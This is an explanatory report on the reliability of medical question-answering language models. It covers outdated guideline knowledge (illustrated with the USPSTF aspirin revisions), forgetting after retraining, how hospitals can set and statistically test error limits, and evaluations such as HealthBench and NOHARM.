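# Medical question-answering language models: reliability requirements, outdated or forgotten clinical knowledge, and the checking of updates

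## How medical question-answering models acquire knowledge and how it goes wrong

A medical question-answering system is software that takes a medical question in ordinary language and returns a written answer. Doctors use such systems to check a treatment between appointments, and members of the public use them to make sense of symptoms or test results. The system is built around a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers add standing instructions, safeguards that block certain answers and, in many products, a search through medical documents.

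Medical advice changes as new trial results come out, but most of a model's knowledge stays as it was when training ended. Further training can update the model, but it can also worsen answers that used to be correct. Anyone deciding whether a hospital or company should rely on such a model therefore has to make that decision before first use and again whenever medical advice or the model changes.

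### How a model comes to hold medical facts

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next word in enormous amounts of text, and a computer adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. The model learns medical facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand. If thousands of passages connect aspirin with bleeding, the weights shift until the model reproduces the connection.

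A model's weights don't store each fact as a separate entry with a date and source, so when a medical society replaces a guideline, the developer has no record to overwrite. The old wording continues to influence the model, to a degree that depends partly on how often it appeared in the training text.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish the roughly three trillion words and word fragments it was trained on. They counted how often the text included the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and appraises the trials on a medical question. The counts fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, since older reviews have had longer to spread across websites and later papers. Vladika and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason why models lean towards older findings. Their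 explanation is plausible, though title counts cannot prove that the imbalance caused any particular wrong answer.

Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This date is only a rough guide to what the model has learned. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that accuracy declines gradually as guidelines get more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A model may therefore have learned little about a guideline published two years before its cutoff.

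Pretraining is expensive, so medical developers usually start from a foundation model, a general model often supplied by another company, and train it further. In continued pretraining, the developer again trains the model to predict the next word, this time on large amounts of text from one field. Developers made PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral this way, by training the general models Llama 2 and Mistral on biomedical research papers. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of example questions and answers, which tends to shape how the model responds as much as the knowledge it contains. Vladika and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o habitually wrote that "studies have shown" an effect without naming any study, and they traced this to fine-tuning.

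A domain-specific model produced by either route can still be out of date, because the medical literature used for further training contains many old findings. In tests by Vladika and colleagues, the two medical models gave outdated verdicts about as often as the general models did.

The alternative to memory is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for each question and passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Developers can then update the system by replacing a document, without changing the model's weights. But the same model still writes the answer, which can reflect its training instead of a retrieved passage when the two conflict.

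### Systems in use at the end of 2026

Medical question-answering products differ in who controls the updates. Anyone can download the weights of open medical models such as Google's MedGemma. A hospital or small developer can run MedGemma on its own computers, train it further, and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it is also responsible for keeping the model current. Use is hard to count because the number of downloads doesn't measure how many people later receive answers.

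Search-based tools for clinicians are easier to measure. The best documented is OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers with citations to the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an October 2026 release about a study in *JAMA*, reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the same study, adds that 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions. A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, where a changed guideline matters most. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar field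 is less likely to notice that a recommendation has lapsed. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use but did not check whether the answers were right.

OpenEvidence now offers US hospitals a free connection to their electronic patient records, as Hughes (2026) reported on 4 December in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The models inside the product keep changing, and the company unveiled three new production models in September, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. A hospital that connects such a tool to its records may therefore be using a different version next year.

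General chatbots reach far more people. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported in July. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Clinicians also regularly use general models, so the professional and public markets overlap. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that few independent evaluations have examined whether general or specialist models improve patient outcomes.

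### How fast the advice moves

How much this matters depends on how often medical conclusions change. Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each into a question, labelled by whether the evidence supports the treatment or claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The verdict changed for 512 (33%) of the 1,535 questions on which Cochrane had published at least two successive reviews. Most often, a question that had lacked enough evidence got an answer. For example, the conclusion on long-term antibiotics to prevent repeat urinary infections in children went from insufficient evidence in 2011 to a small probable benefit in 2019. Earlier studies cited by Vladika and colleagues found that 20 to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions.

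The 33% covers more than two decades, so it is not an annual rate. It also leaves out 12,122 questions that Cochrane reviewed only once. Counting those, the verdict is known to have changed for about 4% of the whole set. The true share could be higher, because nobody had rechecked the questions reviewed only once. Using three broad verdicts also misses a good deal, because advice can change a lot while the evidence still supports the basic claim, as happened with aspirin.

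Professional bodies often revise their clinical guidelines every few years. Guan and colleagues assembled 3,411 chains of guidelines, each tracing one organisation's revisions of its advice on one topic, and most chains spanned less than ten years. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity issued versions for 2018, 2022 and 2024 as new drugs arrived. Revisions can also stall. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel whose grades determine which preventive services most US insurers must cover at no charge to patients, met in November 2026 to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025 (AcademyHealth, 2026, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*). A draft on vitamin D and calcium has been waiting since 2024. A model that faithfully repeats the latest official advice can therefore still lag behind the evidence.

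The same task force has revised its advice on aspirin, which many healthy people have taken in small daily doses for decades to prevent a first heart attack. Aspirin reduces clotting, which also makes bleeding more likely. The task force weighed this benefit and harm in USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), which it now marks as out of date, and again in the replacement, USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022). Both apply to adults with no known heart disease or stroke and no raised risk of bleeding. The table shows the advice and the task force's letter grades for people with an estimated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 10% or more.

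| Age | 2016 advice | 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Evidence insufficient (I) | Individual decision (C) |
| 50–59 | Start, if willing and likely to live ten more years (B) | Individual decision (C) |
| 60–69 | Individual decision (C) | Do not start (D) |
| 70 and over | Evidence insufficient (I) | Do not start (D) |

No age group went straight from "start" to "do not start", so the statement that starting aspirin is a choice to make with your doctor is current advice for a 55-year-old but outdated for a 65-year-old. In 2016 the task force also counted protection against bowel cancer among aspirin's benefits, but in 2022 it judged the evidence for that inadequate. An answer that gives the right age limit but still promises protection against bowel cancer reflects only part of the revision.

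A wrong answer about low-dose aspirin can put someone in hospital. In the trials the task force pooled in 2022, it raised the odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. It lowered the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12%, with no significant effect on deaths from heart disease and stroke. The relative increase in bleeding is similar at all ages, but older people bleed more often to begin with, so the same increase means more extra bleeds after 60. In the task force's simulations, people who started aspirin in their sixties generally lost life-years, and those who started in their seventies lost life-years and years in good health.

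A system can also make the opposite error and apply the 2022 advice too broadly. That advice is about starting aspirin in people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. A system that applies it to a heart-attack survivor could lead that person to stop taking a drug that helps prevent a second attack.

### One wrong answer, four causes

Suppose a healthy 64-year-old man with a 12% ten-year cardiovascular risk asks whether he should start taking aspirin, and the system replies that it is a matter of personal choice. That answer was correct in 2016 but has been outdated since the 2022 statement. The reply alone doesn't show why the system got it wrong, and the right fix depends on the cause.

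The model may never have learned of the change. Its training text may end before April 2022, or the new statement may appear so rarely, compared with years of articles repeating the old one, that the model barely learned it. Developers can check by switching off any document search and asking the model, in several wordings, what the task force advised in 2022. If it cannot answer, they have to supply the missing knowledge through retrieval or further training, because better instructions cannot draw out knowledge that the weights do not contain.

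A model can also have learned the new advice and still give the old. It answers correctly when asked directly about the 2022 statement, but gives the 2016 advice when presented with the 64-year-old's case and no date. This model would pass a test made up only of direct questions, so the tester has to pair each one with a patient's case and check whether the answers disagree. When Guan and colleagues offered models current and superseded advice side by side, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the superseded option 15% of the time, although that figure doesn't separate cases where the model hadn't learned of a change from cases where it had but didn't apply it. If the model has already learned the new advice, the remedy is to get the model to use it, by instructing it to give the latest recommendation and its date, supplying the current text with the question, or fine-tuning it on cases where the two versions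 conflict.

Further training can also cause forgetting, the loss of something the model could previously answer. For example, a developer might train the 2022 aspirin advice into a model that used to handle heart-attack survivors correctly. The new version might answer the 64-year-old well but wrongly advise the survivors against aspirin. Testing only the new version would reveal the bad answer but not whether the training caused it, because a model that has lost a fact looks the same as one that never had it. To detect forgetting, the developer needs a regression set, a fixed set of test cases run on both the old and new versions. A hospital whose supplier has already replaced the model may have no old version to run, so it needs to have saved the earlier answers. The developer can fix forgetting by going back to the previous version or repeating the training with older material mixed in.

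Guan and colleagues suggest that forgetting may explain why models answered questions about historical guidelines 25% to 54% as accurately as questions about current ones. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because it compares a model's answers about two dates rather than its answers before and after training.

Finally, the system may retrieve the right guidance and apply it wrongly. For example, a woman of 68 may have taken aspirin since she was 52. The system retrieves the 2022 statement, which recommends against starting aspirin at 60 or older, and wrongly tells her to stop. The task force treated continuing as a separate question, and its modelling suggested considering stopping at around 75. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, lists errors of interpretation despite accurate citations among that product's limitations. Citations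 make such errors harder to catch, because a reader who checks only that the source exists will not notice them.

Guan and colleagues describe a related case in which a model answered wrongly even though the search had found the correct guideline. They attribute the error to conflicting documents added by a web search, though they base that explanation mainly on a single worked example. A tester can find the cause by removing the search and supplying the correct passage with the question by hand. If the model then answers correctly, the search was delivering the wrong documents or too many of them, and the developer should filter by date and source. If the answer is still wrong, the model is misapplying the text to the patient, and the developer needs a more capable model or an explicit check that the patient belongs to the group the recommendation covers. Training the 2022 advice into the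 weights would do little for the woman of 68, because the system already had the correct text and misapplied it.

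## Setting the reliability requirement

Before anyone can test a medical question-answering system, someone has to define "reliable" as a requirement that a test could show the system fails to meet. For the aspirin advice above, a hospital could require that when one of its doctors asks whether an adult should start aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, fewer than 1 in 100 answers depart from the current USPSTF statement in a way that could cause a serious bleed. It could also require answers to follow a new statement within 14 days of its publication. "The system gives reliable advice on heart disease" is too vague to test, because a supplier can dismiss any bad answer as an exception.

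A tester can check every part of that sentence. Each part is also a choice that another hospital might reasonably make differently.

### Who asks, and about what

The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines two terms that are useful for setting a reliability requirement. "Intended use" covers the patients, users and setting that the manufacturer has in mind. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The standard covers software, and makers of products that don't legally count as medical devices can follow the same process.

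If a company sells a system to cardiologists, emergency doctors with access to it will predictably use it too, since the OpenEvidence study found that clinicians often ask about fields other than their own. A test set of only cardiologists' questions, in their vocabulary, would miss much of the real use.

The system should not answer some questions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice beyond a feature's declared purpose as a risk even when the advice is correct. The requirement therefore needs to specify what the system does with out-of-scope questions, for example referring the doctor to the on-call pharmacist, and the test set needs to include some of those questions.

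The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on false statements by language models in February 2025. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, some participants proposed sorting uses into "no-go areas", where a model should never work without human oversight, "caution zones", such as summarising records under supervision, and "safe zones", which included patient engagement. Patient engagement could mean appointment reminders or a chatbot that gives medical advice with no clinician involved, so a reliability requirement should classify the questions a model will answer.

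Responsibility also has to rest with someone who can act. The World Health Organization's guidance on large general models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, distinguishes the developer of the model, the provider that builds a health service on it, and the deployer that puts the service into use. A hospital that rents a finished product is a deployer. It cannot retrain the model, but it can restrict who uses the product and refuse a version that fails the hospital's requirement.

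### What counts as an error

Zhou counts an answer as wrong if it contradicts authoritative sources or leaves out a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary. Another error is false certainty, in which an answer presents an open question as settled. A system makes this error if it promises a 55-year-old considering aspirin protection against bowel cancer, because the task force judged the evidence inadequate in 2022.

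The MHRA workshop examined SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines. In 333 tests it produced no "major hallucinations", meaning false statements that could have affected a clinical decision, while OpenAI's GPT-4o produced six in 80. But SmartGuideline also responded 35 times (10.5%) that it lacked the information to answer when the information was available, which GPT-4o never did. A requirement that counts only wrong advice would therefore favour SmartGuideline, but one that also counts unanswered questions might not.

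Workshop participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, especially when the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. SmartGuideline's omissions were milder because the tool openly declined to answer, so the doctor knew to look elsewhere. A fluent answer about aspirin that never mentions bleeding doesn't alert the doctor to the gap. A requirement should therefore set one limit for abstentions and a much stricter one for silent omissions.

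The hospital must also decide what to compare the system with. GPT-4o is a useful baseline for a developer, but a doctor without SmartGuideline would more likely open the guideline or ask a colleague. For a member of the public, the alternative may be no help at all. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, doctors who look up the guideline are right 90% of the time, and a specialist pharmacist is right 99% of the time. The system is then more accurate than the doctors but less accurate than the pharmacist. The comparison is fair only if all of them answer the same questions under the same time pressure.

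### Weighing severity against probability

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It also distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the situation in which someone is exposed to the hazard and from the harm itself. The distinction is useful here because a wrong answer causes harm only when somebody acts on it.

Suppose a service receives 20 questions a day about starting aspirin after 60 and gives outdated advice on one in ten, which makes 730 bad answers a year. If half of them lead someone to start the drug, and 1 in 200 of those people has a serious bleed because of it, the service causes about two serious bleeds a year. In this invented example, more accurate answers would reduce the 730, and having a doctor check the advice would reduce the share of bad answers that people act on. That share may be little more than a guess,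 because, as the MHRA workshop noted, current risk frameworks take no account of how well users can detect false answers.

Severity is seldom expressed as a number, so safety teams usually sort harms into classes. In the safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which concerns England's urgent medical advice line, one death counts as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic". The number of patients affected matters for language models because a model with the old aspirin advice can mislead everyone who asks, while a nurse who misremembers it misleads only the few patients she sees. This may put the same mistake in a higher class when a model makes it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, advises manufacturers to describe each class with examples and to leave out probability, which a name such as "potentially fatal" mixes with severity.

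ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. According to a summary in For The Record, a health-information magazine, WHO wants developers to build models for well-defined tasks "with the necessary accuracy and reliability", which leaves others to decide what level is necessary. English law is more specific about process. Under NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, both the developer and the adopting organisation must carry out a risk assessment, the developer under standard DCB0129 and the adopting organisation under DCB0160.

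The numbers remain the hospital's to choose. The table gives one illustrative set, with the amount of clean testing that each limit demands.

| Harm | Example | Limit on answers | Independent cases without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | A heart-attack survivor stops aspirin on the system's advice and has a fatal second attack | Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Injury that needs hospital care | A 64-year-old starts aspirin on outdated advice and has a stomach bleed | Below 1% | 300 |
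| Delay | A doctor gets no answer and has to look it up | Below 10% | 30 |

SmartGuideline, at 10.5%, would narrowly miss the last limit.

### What a clean test proves

The last column is calculated from the chance that none of *n* independent test cases has a severe error, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if a fraction *p* of answers contains one. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one error. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 cases without a severe error support a rate "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

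By the same rule, SmartGuideline's 333 tests without a major hallucination support an upper bound of about 0.9% on its rate of major hallucinations. A tool that produced one in every 110 questions would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 333 tests. The bound also assumes that the tests were independent, and the MHRA doesn't report how many distinct questions they covered.

A small error rate can also mean many errors. At a severe error rate of 0.1%, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day makes ten severe errors a day, or 3,650 a year. To show that it makes fewer than one a day, the tester would need about 30,000 test cases without a severe error. If a clinician spent five minutes reviewing each answer, the review would take 2,500 hours.

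A good system can easily fail a test like this. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The hospital can allow one error, but it then needs about 475 cases to support the same "below 1%" claim. It has to choose before testing begins, because a tester who finds an error at case 290 and then keeps adding cases until the figures look acceptable no longer has a 95% bound.

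An overall figure is also weak evidence about small groups of patients. If ten of the 300 cases concern heart-attack survivors and the model answers all ten without error, its error rate for survivors could still be as high as about 26%. WHO asks for published audits with results broken down by type of user, including age, race and disability. Each of these groups needs enough cases of its own.

### The same question asked again

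Thousands of people may ask a system the same question, so it needs to answer correctly repeatedly. If a model is right 95% of the time and its tries are independent, it will be right five times in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

In practice, repeated tries at a question are not independent, because they all draw on the same weights. Two models can both score 95% on a single try at 100 questions but differ in how consistently they answer. If the first is wrong at random on 1 try in 20, whatever the question, it gets about 77 questions right on all five tries. If the second has learned 95 of the answers and is always wrong on the other five, it gets 95 right on all five tries. A doctor who doubts the first model can catch most errors by asking again, but the second repeats its errors, and the doctor may take the repetition for confirmation.

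*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how models behave between these extremes. The team, at Google, wrote 136 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, each with three variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the logic. Eighteen models answered all 544 versions six times. From those tries the team estimated how often a model would be right four times out of four on one version, and how often it would be right on all sixteen tries, four on each of a question's four versions. The independent column below is the single-try score to the fourth power.

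| Model | One try | Four tries, if independent | Four tries, measured | Four versions, four tries each, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The best model's score barely fell when questions were repeated word for word, so nearly all its errors recurred each time. Rewording the questions lowered its score far more. Among the twelve leading models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, and the four-version score was just 2 to 8 percentage points above what it would be if failures on each version were independent. A test that repeats identical questions therefore reveals little about how a model will perform when users word their questions differently. AutoMedica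 took steps to document that SmartGuideline answers identical inputs consistently, but such evidence does not cover reworded questions.

None of these questions is medical, and the percentages can't be used as estimates for medical questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so everyday failure rates should be lower. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only questions, which are closer to a doctor's typed query, the nine leading models got all sixteen tries right 83% to 97% of the time. The finding most relevant to medicine may be that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. A system could make the same kind of mistake with the 68-year-old woman who has taken aspirin for years by answering the more common question of whether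 to start it.

Unaided people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so a standard based on human performance would not require perfection. But Kelly and colleagues asked each person only once, so their study cannot show whether people are more consistent than models.

The tester can write several wordings of each high-risk case, ask each one several times, and count the case as failed if any answer contains a severe error. Each case still counts once towards *n*, because asking 300 questions ten times does not produce 3,000 independent cases. The requirement should also specify the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues set Gemini 4 Carbon to reason less before answering, its score across four versions fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A supplier therefore can't rely on tests at a high setting if it serves customers at a cheaper one.

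### How soon a change must appear

The simplest starting point for a deadline on new advice is the day a named body publishes its final recommendation. Naming the body matters because professional organisations revise their guidelines at different times and can disagree. The deadline is met when the live system's answers reflect every clinically relevant part of the revision. For the 2022 aspirin statement, those parts are the age limits, the 10% risk threshold, the removal of the supposed protection against bowel cancer, and the restriction to people who are not already taking the drug.

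The length of the deadline for an update can be based on the harm a delay would cause. Suppose the service that gets 20 questions a day about starting aspirin after 60 answers all of them with the old advice until it is updated. It would give outdated answers to 1,800 people under a 90-day release cycle, compared with 280 under a 14-day deadline. With the earlier assumptions about who acts on the advice and who bleeds, the longer wait would cause four or five serious bleeds, compared with fewer than one for the shorter wait. An update about a new treatment that is only slightly more convenient than the old one could reasonably wait for the next release.

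When outdated advice could cause severe harm, a hospital can set two deadlines. The system must stop giving the old advice within a day or two, if necessary by declining the question or attaching a warning, and then has weeks to fully incorporate the new advice. Some doctors will get no answer for a while, but that harm is in the mildest row of the severity table.

Such terms belong in the contract. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that turn consultations into notes, tells buyers to set clear expectations for correcting errors and to include software updates in service agreements. That wording comes from the second version; NHS England published a third in July 2026. The guidance also tells adopters to collect their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's, so the hospital does not have to rely on the supplier's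 word that it met a deadline.

### Whether a fixed threshold fits open questions

A single error rate is a questionable measure of a medical system's reliability because people can ask the system anything. Khozam (2025), a hospital pharmacist, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that England's two risk standards were designed for predictable software with fixed rules. They assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks and that conditions in use match those in the test, and Khozam thinks AI breaks these assumptions. If so, a hospital can learn little from an error rate below 1% on a fixed set of cases about how the system will handle questions that nobody thought to include. Clinicians also disagree about some answers, so the error count depends partly on who marks them. The probability of a rare harm may be impossible to estimate,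 and ISO (2020) devotes a clause of its companion guidance to this problem.

These objections count heavily against one overall threshold, but less against limits on specific errors within a stated scope. Reviewers may disagree about how good an answer about tiredness is, but few would dispute that it is wrong to tell a heart-attack survivor to stop aspirin without a medical reason. A hospital can list such answers in advance and allow none of them in testing. Where nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, its severity can determine whether the system may answer without a clinician checking. Participants in the MHRA workshop similarly wanted developers to set limits on false statements before approval and monitor them afterwards, using the figures to support expert judgement, not replace it.

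Khozam's point about conditions in use is the hardest to answer. A sample of last year's questions can't represent the questions people will ask after a new drug or an outbreak, and the hospital can't tell from the old percentage that it no longer applies. A requirement can only partly solve this, by stating how often the hospital must draw a new sample of real questions and repeat the test.

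## Testing the answers before first use

Once a hospital has written down its reliability requirement, it needs evidence that a particular system meets it. Test methods range from exam questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, to trials in working clinics, which take months. Each case costs more to test as the conditions get closer to real use, so most published scores come from the cheaper methods.

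### Examination questions

Research on medical models relies mostly on three sets of examination-style questions. MedQA takes its questions from licensing examinations, mainly the one US doctors must pass, and MedMCQA uses questions from Indian entrance examinations for specialist training. Both are multiple choice. PubMedQA gives the model the summary of a research paper and a question to answer with yes, no or maybe. Every question in the three sets has one recorded answer, so marking needs no medical judgement.

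Leading models score so high on these tests that a higher score no longer reliably identifies the better model. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 sets of medical test questions and found that leading models got 84% to 90% right on questions in the style of the US licensing examination. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, had already reached 96% on MedQA.

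An examination question also provides patient details and possible answers that a doctor would normally have to work out. A question about aspirin would give the patient's age, ten-year risk and bleeding history, then offer four options. A doctor who types "should my 64-year-old start aspirin?" gives only the age, so the system has to raise the missing points itself. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a system would leave out a warning, because the model never writes an answer.

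The same review reports scores of 45% to 69% on tests that imitate practice by having models work through cases, hold conversations or use patient records. Gong and colleagues read the difference as a gap between knowledge and practice, but the percentages come from different tests with different scoring, so the difference doesn't measure a loss of ability. A study they cite is better evidence because it compared two ways of presenting cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case summary to 62.7% when they had to talk with the patient.

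### Written answers marked against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models' written answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote the marking criteria. For the aspirin question, one criterion might award points for saying that people aged 60 or older should not start taking it, and another might deduct points for promising protection against bowel cancer. A second language model, the grader, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

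The best early HealthBench score was 60%. Gong and colleagues list this as a success rate, but it doesn't mean 60% of the answers were right. A model could reach 60% by omitting minor advice from every answer, or by giving many perfect answers and some dangerous ones. A hospital whose requirement limits the rate of severe errors therefore can't calculate that rate from a HealthBench score.

Newer rubric tests use questions closer to real ones and leave models more room for improvement. OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats with clinicians. *LiveMedBench* (2026) used an automated rubric to score 38 models on cases chosen to exclude anything they might have seen in training. GPT-5.2, then a leading general model, scored 39.2%.

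Rubrics can also count omissions separately from errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared 30 models on cases from the first investigation of a cancer to follow-up, and 29 of them left out required items more often than they got them wrong. During the first investigations, the models omitted 33.4% of the decisions the rubric required and made the wrong decision on only 0.3%. A tester who checked only for false statements would have missed these omissions.

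A rubric can't credit or penalise anything its writers didn't think of. It may also reward fluent, well-organised answers, and further training can improve a model's style before its factual knowledge.

### Harm review by clinicians

The hospital's requirement is about harm, so the most relevant written test has clinicians rate how harmful the answers could be. In an early attempt, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023), raters assumed that somebody would act on each answer and estimated the worst likely result, from no harm to death. They judged 29.7% of the answers from Flan-PaLM, a general Google model, potentially harmful. Singhal and colleagues called these ratings subjective, partly because the raters had no particular use of the model in mind. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises later work by Draelos and colleagues, in which four general models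 gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions.

The most detailed harm review is NOHARM, which Wu and colleagues, a team centred on Stanford and Harvard, describe in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They fully revised the paper in July 2026, so scores quoted from earlier versions may differ. The team started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists about patients. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details so that patients could not be identified. Specialists approved every case and its recommendations. The team also made ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

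The team then listed what a doctor might do in each case. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions, and physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, leaving 4,249. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians rated the actions, with three physicians rating each one independently. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out could cause severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
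| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it could cause mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise the team moved it down a level, so one unusually cautious physician could not alone cause an action to be counted as a severe error. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions.

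Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical documents. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. The rest were errors of commission, where the system recommended something harmful. The hospital's stricter limit on silent omissions therefore applies to the more common type of severe error.

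These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, not how many patients were injured. The team also tested a "Do Nothing" baseline, a blank response that recommends no action, which carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A blank response can only omit things, so about 37% of the cases included at least one action that all three physicians thought too important to miss. The worst system, at 24.6%, was better than no advice, but by less than one would expect from its licensing examination score.

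The marking was strict. An action that an answer only implied often counted as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might consider someone else's job. The cases were also puzzling enough that primary-care doctors had chosen to refer them, so the rates may not apply to routine questions.

Systems are ranked by a score that combines completeness and correctness, with mild, moderate and severe items weighted 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case requires two severe actions, one moderate and one mild, for a total weight of 57. A system that recommends all but one of the severe actions covers 33 of the 57, so its completeness is 58%. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its correctness is 100%, and the combined score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 73%. Missing one of the four actions lowers the score this much because that omission could cause severe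 harm.

The 1,100 tasks provide less evidence than 1,100 independent cases would, because a system tends to do equally well or badly on all eleven versions of a case. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 115 to 185 independent cases. If a system made no severe errors on NOHARM, the 3/*n* rule would at best show that its severe error rate is below about 1.6%, so it would need more testing to show that it meets the hospital's 1% limit.

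### Checking the grader and the questions

Clinicians can't mark thousands of written answers for every new product, so language models do most of the marking. Wu and colleagues checked their grader against 1,410 judgements by three physicians. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.78 between the physicians themselves.

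*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found much worse agreement between its automated judge and its clinicians, with a kappa of only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The judge labeled 50.0% of decisions unsafe, while the clinicians labeled 23.5% unsafe. When the judge rated the harm as severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71.0% of the time.

The two graders had different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. NOHARM's grader only checks whether an answer contains an action that physicians have already rated. The judge in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* had to estimate the harm itself, and even the clinicians agreed with each other less on harm than on anything else. A hospital that builds its own test should have clinicians rate the possible errors in advance and use a model only to match answers to those errors.

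Graders are weakest at noticing missing information. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight grader designs in which researchers removed a fact from a clinical note. The graders distinguished the shortened note from the original little better than chance, although they detected added and altered facts well. Detection of omissions partly recovered when the graders had to check each fact separately, which is close to what a NOHARM-style list of required actions makes them do.

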